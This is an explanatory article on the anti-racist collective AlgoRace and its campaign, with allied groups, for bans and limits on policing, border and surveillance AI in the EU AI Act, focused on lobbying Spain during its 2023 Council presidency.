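# AlgoRace's advocacy on the EU AI Act and Spain's 2023 Council presidency

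## What is AlgoRace, and how was the AI Act negotiated?

AlgoRace is a Spanish anti-racist collective that does research and campaigns on artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2022 and 2024, it worked with Spanish and European coalitions to press EU lawmakers for bans and limits on AI in policing, border control and surveillance. They wanted these written into the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI. They directed much of this pressure at the Spanish government because Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2023 and negotiated the law on behalf of the member states.

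### Origins and people

The AlgoRace collective started work in October 2021, according to *Hablar del racismo y la raza del algoritmo* (2024) by Youssef M. Ouled, a journalist who writes about racism and coordinates AlgoRace. The public launch came some months later, in 2022. La Marea's news item on the launch, *AlgoRace, una herramienta contra el uso racista de la Inteligencia Artificial*, gives the date only as "this Tuesday", but the year can be inferred because the article dates Amnesty International's April 2021 criticism of the Commission's proposal to April of the previous year.

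La Marea named four members of the team: Ouled; Paula Guerra Cáceres, a former president of the anti-racist organisation SOS Racismo Madrid; and two AI researchers, Ana Valdivia, then at King's College London, and Javier Sánchez Monedero of the University of Córdoba. It is less clear whether all four founded the group, since Ouled writes that "we" put together a team without saying who "we" were. *Towards open and inclusive artificial intelligence*, from the Catalan network of digital centres Punt TIC, counted six members in 2022, three racialised and three white. The group uses "racialised" for people whom a society marks out as a separate race, whether by skin colour, dress or religion, and ranks lower.

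AlgoRace wanted people who work on AI to talk about racism, and it wanted anti-racist organisations, which were busy with police stops and immigration law, to take an interest in AI. It also intended to take proposals to public institutions. Ouled recalls that soon after it started, the group advised on a non-binding motion in the Spanish parliament about biometric systems at the border.

### Why AlgoRace blames institutions

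*Una introducción a la IA y la discriminación algorítmica para movimientos sociales* (Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero, 2022) sets out AlgoRace's thinking for activists with no technical training. Ouled and Guerra Cáceres coordinated the report, and AlgoRace published it in its own name, so it is a better guide to the group's own views than the many joint letters that came later.

They argue that a police database records the crime officers come across, not how much crime each neighbourhood has. Officers come across most crime where they patrol most. A program trained on the database sends patrols back to the same streets, where they find more offences, which are then added to the database. Their example is PredPol, an American crime-forecasting program that uses mathematics from earthquake models. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared PredPol's forecasts of drug crime with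 estimates of where drug users lived. The forecasts clustered in racialised neighbourhoods, although the estimates showed users living all over the city.

Someone also has to decide what a system is for and whom to use it on. In most of the cases in the report, officials, police or employers made those decisions, and the systems were used on people who were poor, migrant or racialised. RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, gives white-collar offenders low scores because its designers did not build it with white-collar crime in mind. VeriPol, a Spanish police tool for spotting false crime reports, was trained on examples that a single officer had sorted into true and false. Its designers reported 83.54% accuracy, but Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero note that this figure measures how often the tool agreed with that officer's labels, which could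 themselves be wrong.

An Austrian case shows the same problem in arithmetic. Austria's public employment service estimated jobseekers' prospects by adding up weights. In the simplified version that the report prints, everyone starts at 0.10. Being a woman takes off 0.14, being over 50 takes off 0.70, coming from an EU country adds 0.16 and coming from outside the EU takes off 0.05. On those items alone, a woman over 50 from outside the EU scores

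0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 − 0.05 = −0.79,

while a man under 30 from an EU country scores 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26. The service then cut its support for people with the lowest prospects, and for those with the highest, reasoning that help would make little difference to either.

Those weights may describe the Austrian labour market quite accurately, and social scientists use models of this type to document discrimination. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero object to using a description of a population to make decisions about one person in it. A woman now gets less help finding work because employers have passed over women like her in the past.

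Correcting an algorithm's statistics is therefore not enough. The report's glossary distinguishes bias from discrimination. An algorithm is biased if it gives different results for different demographic groups, while discrimination is broader and can occur even when the algorithm is unbiased. For example, fingerprint matching has no built-in bias against any group, yet the EU uses it, through its Eurodac database, to tie asylum seekers to the one country responsible for their claim. EU citizens don't face this restriction, and a more accurate scanner would only make it more strictly enforced.

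Hiring a more diverse group of engineers does not solve this either. The authors support doing so, and cite a Spanish government estimate that women make up less than a quarter of the people working in AI. But Ouled doubts that diversity is a cure, because institutions apply AI under instructions that already disadvantage some populations, whoever wrote the code. Xarxanet's *Decolonizing technology*, an account of a talk he gave in Barcelona, summarizes his position as "combat racism to transform technology."

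Ouled illustrates this with SyRI, a system the Dutch social affairs ministry used to look for welfare fraud. It linked government records on people's jobs, income, property, debts, pensions and education, and picked out those who looked like a fraud risk. The authorities ran it mainly on low-income neighbourhoods. Civil-society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague halted the system for breaching the right to private life. The judges also warned that it could stigmatise and discriminate.

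Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero concede that the scoring itself may have treated everyone alike, but they consider the choice to run it on districts with many migrant and racialised residents explicit racial profiling. "Explicit" is too strong, because officials made that choice by neighbourhood. But they are right that an even-handed formula doesn't help people if it is applied only where they live.

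Ouled's own account needs more caution. He writes that most of SyRI's hits were false positives, but according to the 2022 report, no figures on false positives were available. He also writes that families lost their homes and even their children, which sounds like a different Dutch affair, the childcare-benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

AlgoRace largely accepts the objection that if institutions are what discriminate, a law about software leaves the cause in place. It wrote in its 2022 report that regulation is not enough, and that transparent, unbiased systems would not remove the injustice of the border itself. Ouled still thought the AI Act was worth having despite its gaps, because it would bring limits and a standard of transparency where there had been none.

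### How the Act sorts AI

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, so very different rules can apply to the same software. Face recognition, for example, appears in every one of the Act's categories.

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The version adopted in 2024 had eight, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of photos to build face-recognition databases, and predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone. The list also includes police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. The Act calls this remote biometric identification (RBI), which means recognizing people at a distance by their bodily features, either live or later from recordings.

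When police search old recordings for a face, they are using a high-risk system. The Act allows such systems but applies its main duties to them. Article 6 covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. The second, which matters far more here, is AI for the uses listed in Annex III. These fall into eight areas, including policing, migration and border control, education, employment and access to public benefits. The provider, who develops the system, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the authority or company that uses the system, also has duties. For example, public bodies must usually study how the system may harm people's rights before they use it, which the Act calls a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

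Article 6 also lets a provider treat a system of a kind listed in Annex III as not high-risk if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

Below the high-risk level the duties are light. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label deepfakes. Unlocking a phone with one's own face involves almost no duties under the Act. (Large general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of rules.)

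Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency using face recognition purely for national security need not follow the Act. The Commission's original proposal had another large gap, which Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero identified in 2022. The proposal listed several migration uses of AI as high-risk, but its Article 83 largely exempted the EU's existing migration databases, including Eurodac.

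### Who decides, and what a presidency can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws like the AI Act. (AlgoRace's report and Ouled's article both mistakenly attribute the 2021 proposal to the European Parliament.) Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then each work out a position. Both must approve the law for it to pass. Their negotiators try to agree on a common text in closed-door meetings with the Commission, called trilogues.

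The Council's December 2022 position on the AI Act gave police more leeway than Parliament's and excluded national security from the law. In its June 2023 position, Parliament added bans on remote biometric identification in public spaces, on predictive policing based on profiling, location or criminal record, and on emotion recognition by police and border authorities, according to the trade site Casadomo. Anyone who wanted a stricter law in the second half of 2023 therefore needed the Council to change its position, and Spain was in charge of the Council's text as holder of its presidency.

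The Council presidency rotates among member states every six months. The government that holds it chairs the Council's meetings, sets the agenda, drafts compromises, and negotiates with Parliament on the Council's behalf in the trilogues. Carme Artigas, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led those talks for Spain.

All of this gave Spain real influence, but it was negotiating for 27 governments and could offer Parliament only what enough of them would accept. To adopt the law, the Council needed at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population between them. Spain had one vote, like every other member state, and as chair it was expected by custom to act as a neutral broker. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a law, and Ouled writes that countries such as France and Germany threatened in the final phase to reject the result. So even a sympathetic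 minister in Madrid could promise little more than to propose a ban and argue for it.

Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act*, a law firm's note from the first days of the presidency, reported that Spain's government also wanted a deal before the end of 2023. The government had promised a text that would protect fundamental rights without undermining innovation, while executives from 160 companies were warning about the harm to innovation. A general election on 23 July added to the uncertainty. The deadline gave Spain a reason to concede where resistance was strongest, and on policing, the resistance to stricter rules came largely from the governments Spain represented as chair.

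The main dates were these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 6 December 2022: the Council agrees its negotiating position, under the Czech presidency.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position, and trilogues begin.
- 1 July 2023: Spain takes over the Council presidency from Sweden.
- 8 December 2023: negotiators reach a provisional deal.
- 1 January 2024: Belgium takes over the presidency, with the formal votes still to come.
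- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council adopts it.
- 12 July 2024: the EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal. It enters into force on 1 August, with most of its duties due to apply later.

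## What did AlgoRace want banned, restricted or kept within the law?

AlgoRace's demands on the AI Act grew out of an earlier campaign over Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast that border Morocco.

### The border campaign

Spain planned to install face recognition and other biometric checks at the crossings into both cities. The checks were part of the Entry/Exit System, an EU database agreed in 2017 that records when citizens of non-EU countries enter and leave. According to La Marea's *Medio centenar de entidades se oponen al reconocimiento facial*, Spain approved its part in 2019 at a cost of €4.1 million, and planned to start in late 2022 and keep travellers' data for three to five years. Morocco had kept the crossings shut since the pandemic began, and the Spanish government wanted the technology in place when they reopened. It gave the job to a committee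 of several ministries and the CNI, Spain's intelligence agency.

AlgoRace responded together with Lafede.cat, a Catalan federation of social-justice organisations, and Algorights, a Spanish group that works on AI and human rights. Ouled writes that the three launched a network called Fronteras Digitales ("Digital Borders"), which published a manifesto. The manifesto came out in January 2022, and press reports at the time counted about fifty organisations behind it. Ouled, writing in 2024, puts the number close to a hundred.

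The signatories wanted the EU to abolish its smart-border project. If the EU introduced the systems anyway, they wanted travellers to be able to give informed consent, human rights observers to work at the border, and the authorities to allow audits and publish the algorithms, according to Pressenza's translation from the magazine El Salto. The request for consent is the weak part, because a traveller who cannot cross without a face scan is hardly free to refuse one.

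Paula Guerra Cáceres, speaking for AlgoRace, gave La Marea two reasons for opposing the plan. A false match with a terrorist suspect could ruin someone's life, and officials could use the apparent neutrality of mathematics to hide racist policy. Tests by the US standards institute NIST had found more false matches for West African, East African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, though some algorithms developed in China showed no such disadvantage for East Asian faces. Better software could therefore weaken her first objection, but it would not stop officials from using the technology to hide racist policy.

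The non-binding motion on which AlgoRace advised was much milder than the manifesto. Unidas Podemos, the left-wing junior partner in Spain's government, tabled it in March 2022 as motion 161/003867. The text, in Congreso de los Diputados' *Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales* (2022), cites the manifesto but does not call for a ban. It urges the government to ensure that the technical standards for face recognition at the border do not produce discriminatory bias or put civil liberties at risk, and to buy the technology transparently. AlgoRace's own report that year treated unbiased software as insufficient, so the motion does not reliably show how much the group wanted to restrict the technology.

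In the committee debate of 24 March, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, María Carvalho Dantas of the Catalan party ERC praised AlgoRace's work by name. The conservative Partido Popular accepted that the software had biases but wanted a faster rollout, with a person checking the results. The far-right party Vox opposed anything that might make the system less effective. The Socialists, who led the government, promised to vote for the motion, but their speaker, Araujo Morales, corrected one point in it, saying that the new checks came from an EU regulation that Spain was only carrying out.

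That correction showed that the campaign next had to address EU lawmakers, who were already negotiating the AI Act. Members of the Spanish parliament could ask for careful standards, but only EU lawmakers could remove the checks or set binding limits on them across the Union.

AlgoRace later went to see what authorities had installed. EuroMed Rights (2024), in a report it launched jointly with AlgoRace, found that AI was not yet clearly evident in Ceuta, Melilla or the Canary Islands. Protocols were about ten years old, and new technology was arriving slowly and at great expense. The demands were therefore largely preventive in Spain. Other countries were further along. La Spina (2024) lists speech recognition in German and Latvian migration control, and face recognition in Greece, Hungary and Latvia.

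### The bans

The closest thing to AlgoRace's own list of bans is an open letter of 17 May 2023 to Spain, the next holder of the Council presidency. AlgoRace was one of eight Spanish groups that drafted it, according to Statewatch's *Open Letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023). They based it on a 2021 position supported by 123 organisations, and the letter's lines on mass surveillance closely follow AlgorithmWatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, so nobody can tell which words are AlgoRace's. The letter calls for six bans but gives little of the reasoning for each, which is easier to find in Ouled's article and other joint statements.

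**Remote biometric identification.** The groups wanted a ban, without exceptions, on remote biometric identification in public space. It would apply to everyone, including private companies, and cover both live and later use. The Commission's draft banned only live use by police, with exceptions for cases such as a missing child or a terrorist threat. Even under an exception, a system has to scan every face in a crowd to find one, and the cameras, software and database must be ready before the emergency. Searching recordings carries a further danger, because police can decide long after a protest whose presence interests them. The letter does not address the case of a missing child, though a parent would want to know why police may not use a tool that could help.

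**Crime prediction.** The second ban covered predictions, profiles and risk assessments that police, courts or other authorities use to forecast crime. Besides the problem of skewed patrol data, Ouled discusses COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. He loosely describes a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica as showing that white prisoners were twice as likely to go free. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been misclassified as higher risk.

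The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 30% of those with a low score are later rearrested. In group A, 60 out of 100 people score high, and in group B, 20 out of 100 do. Of the 52 people in group A who are never rearrested, 24 (46%) have a high score, compared with 8 of the 64 (12.5%) in group B. A given score carries the same chance of rearrest in each group, but people in group A who are never rearrested are far more likely to be labelled "high risk". As long as rearrest rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can remove both kinds of inequality. This gives campaigners a good reason to ask for a ban instead of a better algorithm.

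A ban would also have drawbacks. Ouled criticises a questionnaire that the Basque police use to estimate the risk of severe violence against a partner. One of its 20 items asks whether the man comes from a culture "different from the Western one". The question is hard to defend, but police use the assessment to protect women. If the tool counted as AI, the ban might have removed the whole assessment, not just that question, and the letter contains no proposal for a replacement.

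**Migration control.** The third ban combined individual risk profiling, forecasting used to stop migration, and AI lie detectors. A fuller case for it appears in Access Now's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, a December 2022 statement that AlgoRace signed but did not draft. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wrote it with three others. Their phrase "people on the move" covers migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. They asked for four bans in this field:

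- *Forecasting used to stop migration.* A program predicts where people will try to cross, and governments use the forecast to close the route, often with the help of a country outside the EU. People who need asylum may then never reach a place where they can ask for it, or may end up back in danger.
- *Automated risk profiling.* A system rates a traveller as a likely offender or security threat from characteristics that the person cannot change, or from guesses based on them. The drafters considered this a breach of the presumption of innocence as well as discrimination.
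- *Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.* The drafters called AI lie detectors pseudo-scientific, and objected to software that finds people "suspicious" because of how they look.
- *RBI at borders and around detention centres.* Face recognition across a border area could deter people from seeking asylum. The May 2023 ban was limited to public space, and a government could argue that a detention centre or a closed border zone is not public, so naming these places mattered.

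The EU spent €341 million on research into border AI between 2007 and 2022, according to Statewatch (2024). Some of that money supported a migration-forecasting system developed in Catalonia. The EU also paid for iBorderCtrl, which researchers tested in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Amnistía Internacional publica una introducción a la defensa de los derechos*, the system questioned travellers, analysed their facial expressions for signs of lying, and gave those it classed as truthful a code that let them cross.

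The strongest defence of profiling is that border guards already judge travellers, often on a hunch, and a program at least applies the same criteria to everybody. AlgoRace's objection to the Austrian jobseeker scores also applies here, because the traveller is judged by what other people of the same nationality or age have done. A refused traveller also has little chance of finding out which criterion led to the refusal.

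**Emotion recognition.** The May letter called for a ban on emotion recognition in all settings, not only migration. People can frown from pain, concentration or fear, and a stressful interview can make an honest person look nervous. The groups made no exception for medicine or research, where a patient might agree to the analysis and benefit from it.

**Biometric categorisation** means sorting people by their physical features without necessarily identifying them, for example when a camera system labels the apparent ethnicity of passers-by. The groups wanted to ban it in public places when it was used to track or judge people, and everywhere when it sorted them by protected characteristics such as race. A ban on identification alone would not cover a system that directs guards towards Black passers-by without identifying them.

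**Manipulation.** The sixth ban concerned systems that may manipulate people or exploit a vulnerable situation in ways that could harm them. The Commission had already proposed a similar ban, but its draft protected groups vulnerable because of age or disability. A vulnerable "situation" is a broader category that could include being in debt or living without residence papers.

The migration bans had the least support among the institutions. Even Parliament's June 2023 position left out the bans on profiling migrants and on using forecasts to block their routes. Access Now criticised this in the headline of *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), which said dangerous surveillance was banned "but not for migrant people at the borders".

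### Which systems should count as high-risk?

The December 2022 statement asked for regulation of other migration tools. The Commission's Annex III already listed lie detectors, risk assessments, checks on travel documents and help with asylum decisions as high-risk uses, and the statement asked for three additions.

AlgoRace's demands also covered biometric identification devices, such as the mobile fingerprint scanners that police use for identity checks. It worried that officers choose whom to check by skin colour, treating it as a sign of migration status. The AI Act's high-risk rules would only partly help, because they can make a provider test the scanner but do not control whom an officer stops.

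The drafters were also concerned about border surveillance, including drones and thermal cameras. They feared it would help authorities carry out pushbacks, in which guards force people back across a border without considering their claims. A thermal image of a boat can also prompt a rescue, which is a reason to regulate the cameras rather than ban them, though the drafters did not make that argument.

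They also wanted to add migration forecasting in general. Governments use forecasts to decide how many beds and staff to provide, and a bad one can leave new arrivals without shelter. This demand is hard to reconcile with the ban on forecasting used to stop people, because the same prediction could go to both a reception agency and a coastguard. To enforce the difference, regulators would need to know who receives each forecast and what they do with it.

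In the May 2023 letter, AlgoRace and its co-drafters asked that every system listed in Annex III count as high-risk "without further ado", because adding uses to the list would achieve little if providers could then opt out. The Commission had proposed the same rule. By September 2023, however, the Council and Parliament each wanted some version of the Article 6 filter. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider who thought its system did not would notify an authority, which would have three months to respond.

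AlgoRace signed Access Now's joint statement against both versions, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. The signatories objected that companies would decide whether the law applied to them. They predicted that countries would interpret the rule differently, authorities would lack the staff to check companies' judgments, and careless developers would gain an advantage over careful ones.

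The case for the filter is that Annex III describes broad areas of use, and some software in those areas does very little. In recruitment, for example, one program might spot duplicate job applications while another ranks the applicants. Holding the first to the same risk management, documentation and oversight requirements as the second would cost money, especially for small companies, and protect almost nobody. Regulators would also spend time on harmless tools that they could spend on dangerous ones.

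This is a good argument for some kind of filter, but it does not show that the provider should operate it. The September signatories exaggerated when they wrote that companies could decide "unilaterally", since Parliament's version gave an authority three months to respond, as they explained in their own footnote. Their criticism fits the Council's wording much better. A risk score at a border is nearly always advice to an officer, so a provider could call it accessory even when the officer follows it every time. Judith Membrives of Lafede.cat had told La Marea in 2022 that when an algorithm contradicts us, we are likely to doubt ourselves before we doubt the machine.

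### Databases and national security

Another gap was the draft's Article 83, which exempted AI in the EU's migration and security databases, however dangerous, if it was already in use or came into use within a year of the Act starting to apply. The exemption would end if later legislation significantly changed the database. The December 2022 signatories named Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database; the Schengen Information System, through which police and border guards share alerts about people and objects; and ETIAS, a planned system for approving visitors who do not need a visa. Together the databases would have room for more than 300 million records.

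The signatories wanted the same rules for these databases as for any other high-risk system. Otherwise, they argued, people's protection would depend on their migration status. This mattered directly to AlgoRace because the draft's list of exempt databases also included the Entry/Exit System, the source of the planned checks at Ceuta and Melilla. Travellers would have to stop at a control point for those checks, which is probably not identification "at a distance", so a ban on remote biometric identification might not have covered them. Removing the Article 83 exemption was the more direct way to regulate any AI used in the checks.

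In the 2022 committee debate, Araujo Morales had defended the Entry/Exit System on the grounds that the database had its own rules on data protection and supervision, and that a police officer would oversee the procedure. Supporters of Article 83 could have made the same argument. The safeguards are real, but rules on who may store and consult a fingerprint serve a different purpose from the AI Act's duties to test the software and document how it works.

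The other gap was the Council's exclusion of national security, which neither the December 2022 statement nor the May 2023 letter mentions. AlgoRace addressed it in July 2023 by signing Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. Thirteen other organisations drafted that text, calling on negotiators to reject the Council's "blanket exemption" for AI developed or used for national security purposes, and separately to remove the exceptions the Council had added for police and migration authorities.

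Governments defending the exclusion could argue that an EU law on AI should not dictate which software an intelligence service may use, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union says national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". But in a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. The case concerned telephone and internet companies that had to hand data to British intelligence agencies. By the same reasoning, EU lawmakers could probably have regulated at least the companies that sell AI to security services.

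The practical worry was that security is hard to separate from ordinary policing. The same border camera can be used to look for terrorist suspects and undocumented workers at the same time. Spain's intelligence agency already sat on the committee preparing the new border. If a government could exempt a system from the Act by giving it a security purpose, the bans and duties would be weakest where AlgoRace most wanted them.

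### Duties, complaints and standards

In the May 2023 letter, AlgoRace and its co-drafters asked that every deployer of a high-risk system register it in a public EU database, and that public authorities register all their AI, whatever its level of risk. People cannot challenge a system they do not know about. A police force's entry need not reveal where or when it uses face recognition, which addresses the usual police objection that publicity helps criminals avoid detection.

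Each deployer of a high-risk system would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it, involve civil society and the people affected, and publish the result in the same database. This demand came closest to AlgoRace's own view of discrimination. The deployer chooses where to use a system, while a provider testing the software cannot know that a city will run it only in poor neighbourhoods, as Dutch officials did with SyRI. The weakness is that an authority would be assessing its own plans, and the groups' main safeguard against an overly favourable assessment was publication.

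The groups also wanted anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to be able to ask for an explanation and object to the decision. The explanation should be in the language the person requested, and suitable for children and people with disabilities. They wanted people to be able to complain to a national authority or go to court, and to take action against the authority if it failed to enforce the law.

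They wanted public-interest organisations to be able to represent people and to file complaints of their own. An asylum seeker may not speak the language, may have already left the country, or may fear that complaining will harm the asylum claim. The July 2023 signatories used the term "standalone complaints" for those an organisation could file without first finding a victim willing to come forward.

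The last demand concerned technical standards. EU product laws often state a goal in general terms and leave the details to European standards bodies, where companies have far more experts and money than campaign groups do. A provider that follows the official standard is then presumed to comply with the law. The May letter warned that these bodies could end up deciding questions of rights, such as when a system is free of bias. The COMPAS dispute shows that this decision is not purely technical, because someone has to choose between scores that mean the same thing for every group and error rates that are equal across groups.

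They asked that nobody use technical standards to judge effects on fundamental rights, and that civil society receive the resources to help write the standards. Their position left companies with a practical difficulty, because a developer told to avoid discriminatory results still needs to know which test to run and what result is good enough. If a standard does not specify these, a regulator or a court has to.

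## How did AlgoRace and its allies press Spain during the negotiations?

AlgoRace and seven other Spanish groups addressed an open letter to the government dated 17 May 2023, six weeks before Spain took over the Council presidency. It was a good time to ask Spain for commitments, because Parliament's main committees had voted for a stricter AI Act on 11 May and serious bargaining with the Council had not yet started.

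### The May letter

AlgoRace helped draft the letter, a bigger role than it is known to have had in any later statement. Two of AlgoRace's partners, Lafede.cat and Algorights, had run the border campaign with it. The others were Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms; Civio, which campaigns for open government; an observatory on work and algorithms; the Institut de Drets Humans de Catalunya, a human rights institute; and CECU, a consumer federation.

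The groups collected 61 signatures, including their own, according to the list Statewatch published, though the true number is probably 60 because the Hay Derecho foundation seems to be listed twice. Amnesty International and Oxfam Intermón signed, as did archivists, consumer associations, a federation of journalists' unions and UNED, Spain's distance-learning university. Such a list was harder for officials to ignore than a small anti-racist collective. But to gain this broad support, AlgoRace gave up some of its emphasis on racism. The letter covers surveillance, inequality and migration, but the word "racism" appears only in the names of signatories.

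Besides their amendments, the groups asked the government for a high-level meeting with civil society before the presidency began, and for assurances about how Spain expected to get the strongest protection of fundamental rights into the final text. The assurances mattered more, because campaigners could have held Spain to a written commitment in December, whereas a meeting might not have changed anything. The Spanish original of the letter, in Amnesty International's *Carta a la Presidencia Española del Consejo de la Unión Europea* (2023), names no minister or department as its recipient, which may have weakened the appeal.

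There is no sign that the government gave the assurances. Whether it granted the meeting is harder to say.

### The meetings with SEDIA

The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI (SEDIA), headed by Carme Artigas, met IA Ciudadana ("Citizen AI"), the Spanish coalition to which AlgoRace belongs, in September 2022 and May 2023. The dates come from an unsigned, undated civil-society proposal on the state's transparency website, the Portal de la Transparencia. The proposal doesn't give the day of the May meeting, which may have taken place before the letter came out. It also doesn't list the attendees, so it is unclear whether "high-level" is accurate.

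The proposal reports only one promise from those meetings, and it concerned Spanish policy rather than the EU negotiations. SEDIA promised to develop OBISAL, an observatory of the social impact of algorithms, with direct and formal participation by civil society. The observatory was already in the government's national AI strategy, so only civil society's role was new. That role was slow to arrive, since the proposal still asks the government to create it.

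This fits an earlier letter much better than the May letter, to which it would have been an irrelevant answer. In September 2022, AlgoRace and six other groups promoted a letter about AESIA, the agency Spain was setting up to supervise AI (Fair Trials, *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación en la Agencia Estatal*, 2022). They asked to help design the agency and set its aims, and for formal channels for talking to the government. They also reminded the government that Spain would hold the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had offered to be the test country for the new law. Six of the seven promoters, including AlgoRace, later promoted the May 2023 letter, and IA Ciudadana probably grew out of these groups.

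Ouled writes that AlgoRace, as a member of the coalition, met several times with SEDIA, the department that would negotiate the AI Act, to argue that the authorities should involve civil society in designing and carrying out AI policy. The surviving accounts suggest that AlgoRace and its allies used the meetings mainly to make this request, and Ouled does not mention any discussion of particular bans.

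Meanwhile, the government was drafting a decree for a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies and public bodies would test AI systems against the future Act. CECU (2023), commenting in its own name, complained that the draft was modelled almost directly on the Council's December 2022 position. The draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It also allowed some systems that Parliament's committees wanted to ban, such as programs that estimate a person's risk of offending and tools police use to detect emotions. CECU asked the government to add the assessment, and wondered whether Spain would test systems that the EU was about to ban.

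The decree is only modest evidence of what Spain wanted from the negotiations, because in May 2023 the governments had agreed on the Council's text and the full Parliament had not yet voted. Still, a government that favoured Parliament's bans would have had good reason to keep the systems they covered out of its own trial.

### July: Spain asks the other governments

Spain's first moves as chair were more encouraging for the campaigners, at least on impact assessments. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* set out the options that Spain was expected to present to national officials, who were due to discuss the AI Act on 5 July.

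The Council's position did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. It relied on the EU's data protection law, which already makes organisations check for high risks when they process personal data. Spain was expected to raise the possibility of moving towards Parliament's position, which required the assessment, but without the six-week consultation Parliament wanted beforehand. A few days later, the presidency asked governments in writing how flexible they could be. The headline of Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* suggested that they might agree, "subject to adjustments".

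This was real progress towards one of the May demands. But AlgoRace and its co-drafters had also asked for civil society and affected people to take part in each assessment, and the consultation was the obvious place for that. Governments' objection to the consultation was understandable, since six weeks is a long wait for an office that wants to start using a fairly ordinary system.

The prospects were worse on the high-risk list. In the first week of the presidency, the discussion was already about what kind of filter to have. Agence Europe reported that governments could keep the Council's approach, adopt Parliament's or look for common ground, perhaps through binding criteria that companies would apply to their own systems. The Commission's original rule, which AlgoRace wanted to restore, was not among the reported options.

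The next big civil-society text came out on 12 July, six days before a trilogue. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) reports that 150 organisations backed it. AlgoRace and four other promoters of the May letter signed it, but Access Now lists none of them among the drafters. The statement was addressed to the EU institutions together, without singling out Spain, and its demands were much the same as those in the May letter.

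AlgoRace signed again in September, joining a statement about the Article 6 filter. Access Now, the European consumer organisation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, headed the list of signatories. The argument was the one AlgoRace had made in May, and far more organisations now backed it, but by then both Parliament and the Council had committed themselves to some kind of filter.

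### IA Ciudadana's declaration

On 5 October 2023 the Spanish coalition IA Ciudadana (2023) published a declaration on the AI Act under its own name, in Catalan, Spanish and English. The declaration describes IA Ciudadana as a coalition of 16 social organisations but does not name them. Ouled identifies AlgoRace as a member, so the declaration can count as the position of a coalition to which AlgoRace belonged, but it is not known whether AlgoRace wrote any of it.

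The name was in use before the declaration. CECU had used it in May for the organisations working together on AI, and the proposal on the transparency website also applies it to the 2022 meeting, though perhaps retroactively.

The coalition put participation first. It wanted the public to have clear information about what the bodies regulating AI do, what is on their agendas and how people can take part. It argued that people have a right to a say in public matters that affect their lives, and that decisions made with a diverse public are fairer and more legitimate.

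There is a decent case for hearing these 16 organisations, particularly those run by migrants and racialised people, though not for giving them a right to decide. Nobody elected them, and ministers and members of the European Parliament already represent the public. That objection is fair for many laws, but it is weaker here because most of the people affected by border AI cannot vote in the countries that use it. The trilogues were also closed, and companies were lobbying too.

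The coalition repeated its demand that every system in Annex III count as high-risk, saying that the wolf should not decide whether to guard the hens. It asked for public impact assessments in which affected groups take part. It also called for five of the six bans in the May letter, omitting the ban on biometric categorisation. The omission may not be significant, since the declaration is short. The coalition addressed regulators "in the specific context of the Spanish presidency", but no longer asked for a meeting or for assurances.

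By late October, some campaigners had turned to keeping Parliament firm. Before the trilogue on the 24th, Lafede.cat joined Access Now, EDRi, Amnesty International and others in a letter to Parliament's negotiators. They warned that two and a half years of work would have been for nothing if Parliament gave up its bans and the impact assessments, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong*. It is unclear whether AlgoRace signed. Parliament already held most of the positions the campaigners wanted, and keeping it from conceding was easier than persuading 27 governments.

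### The last weeks

Besides its end-of-year deadline, the government had to consider its reputation, because it was presenting Spain abroad as a leader on AI. In November it hosted the assembly of the European AI Alliance, where it promoted a declaration on AI cooperation that Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Germany and others signed, according to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023).

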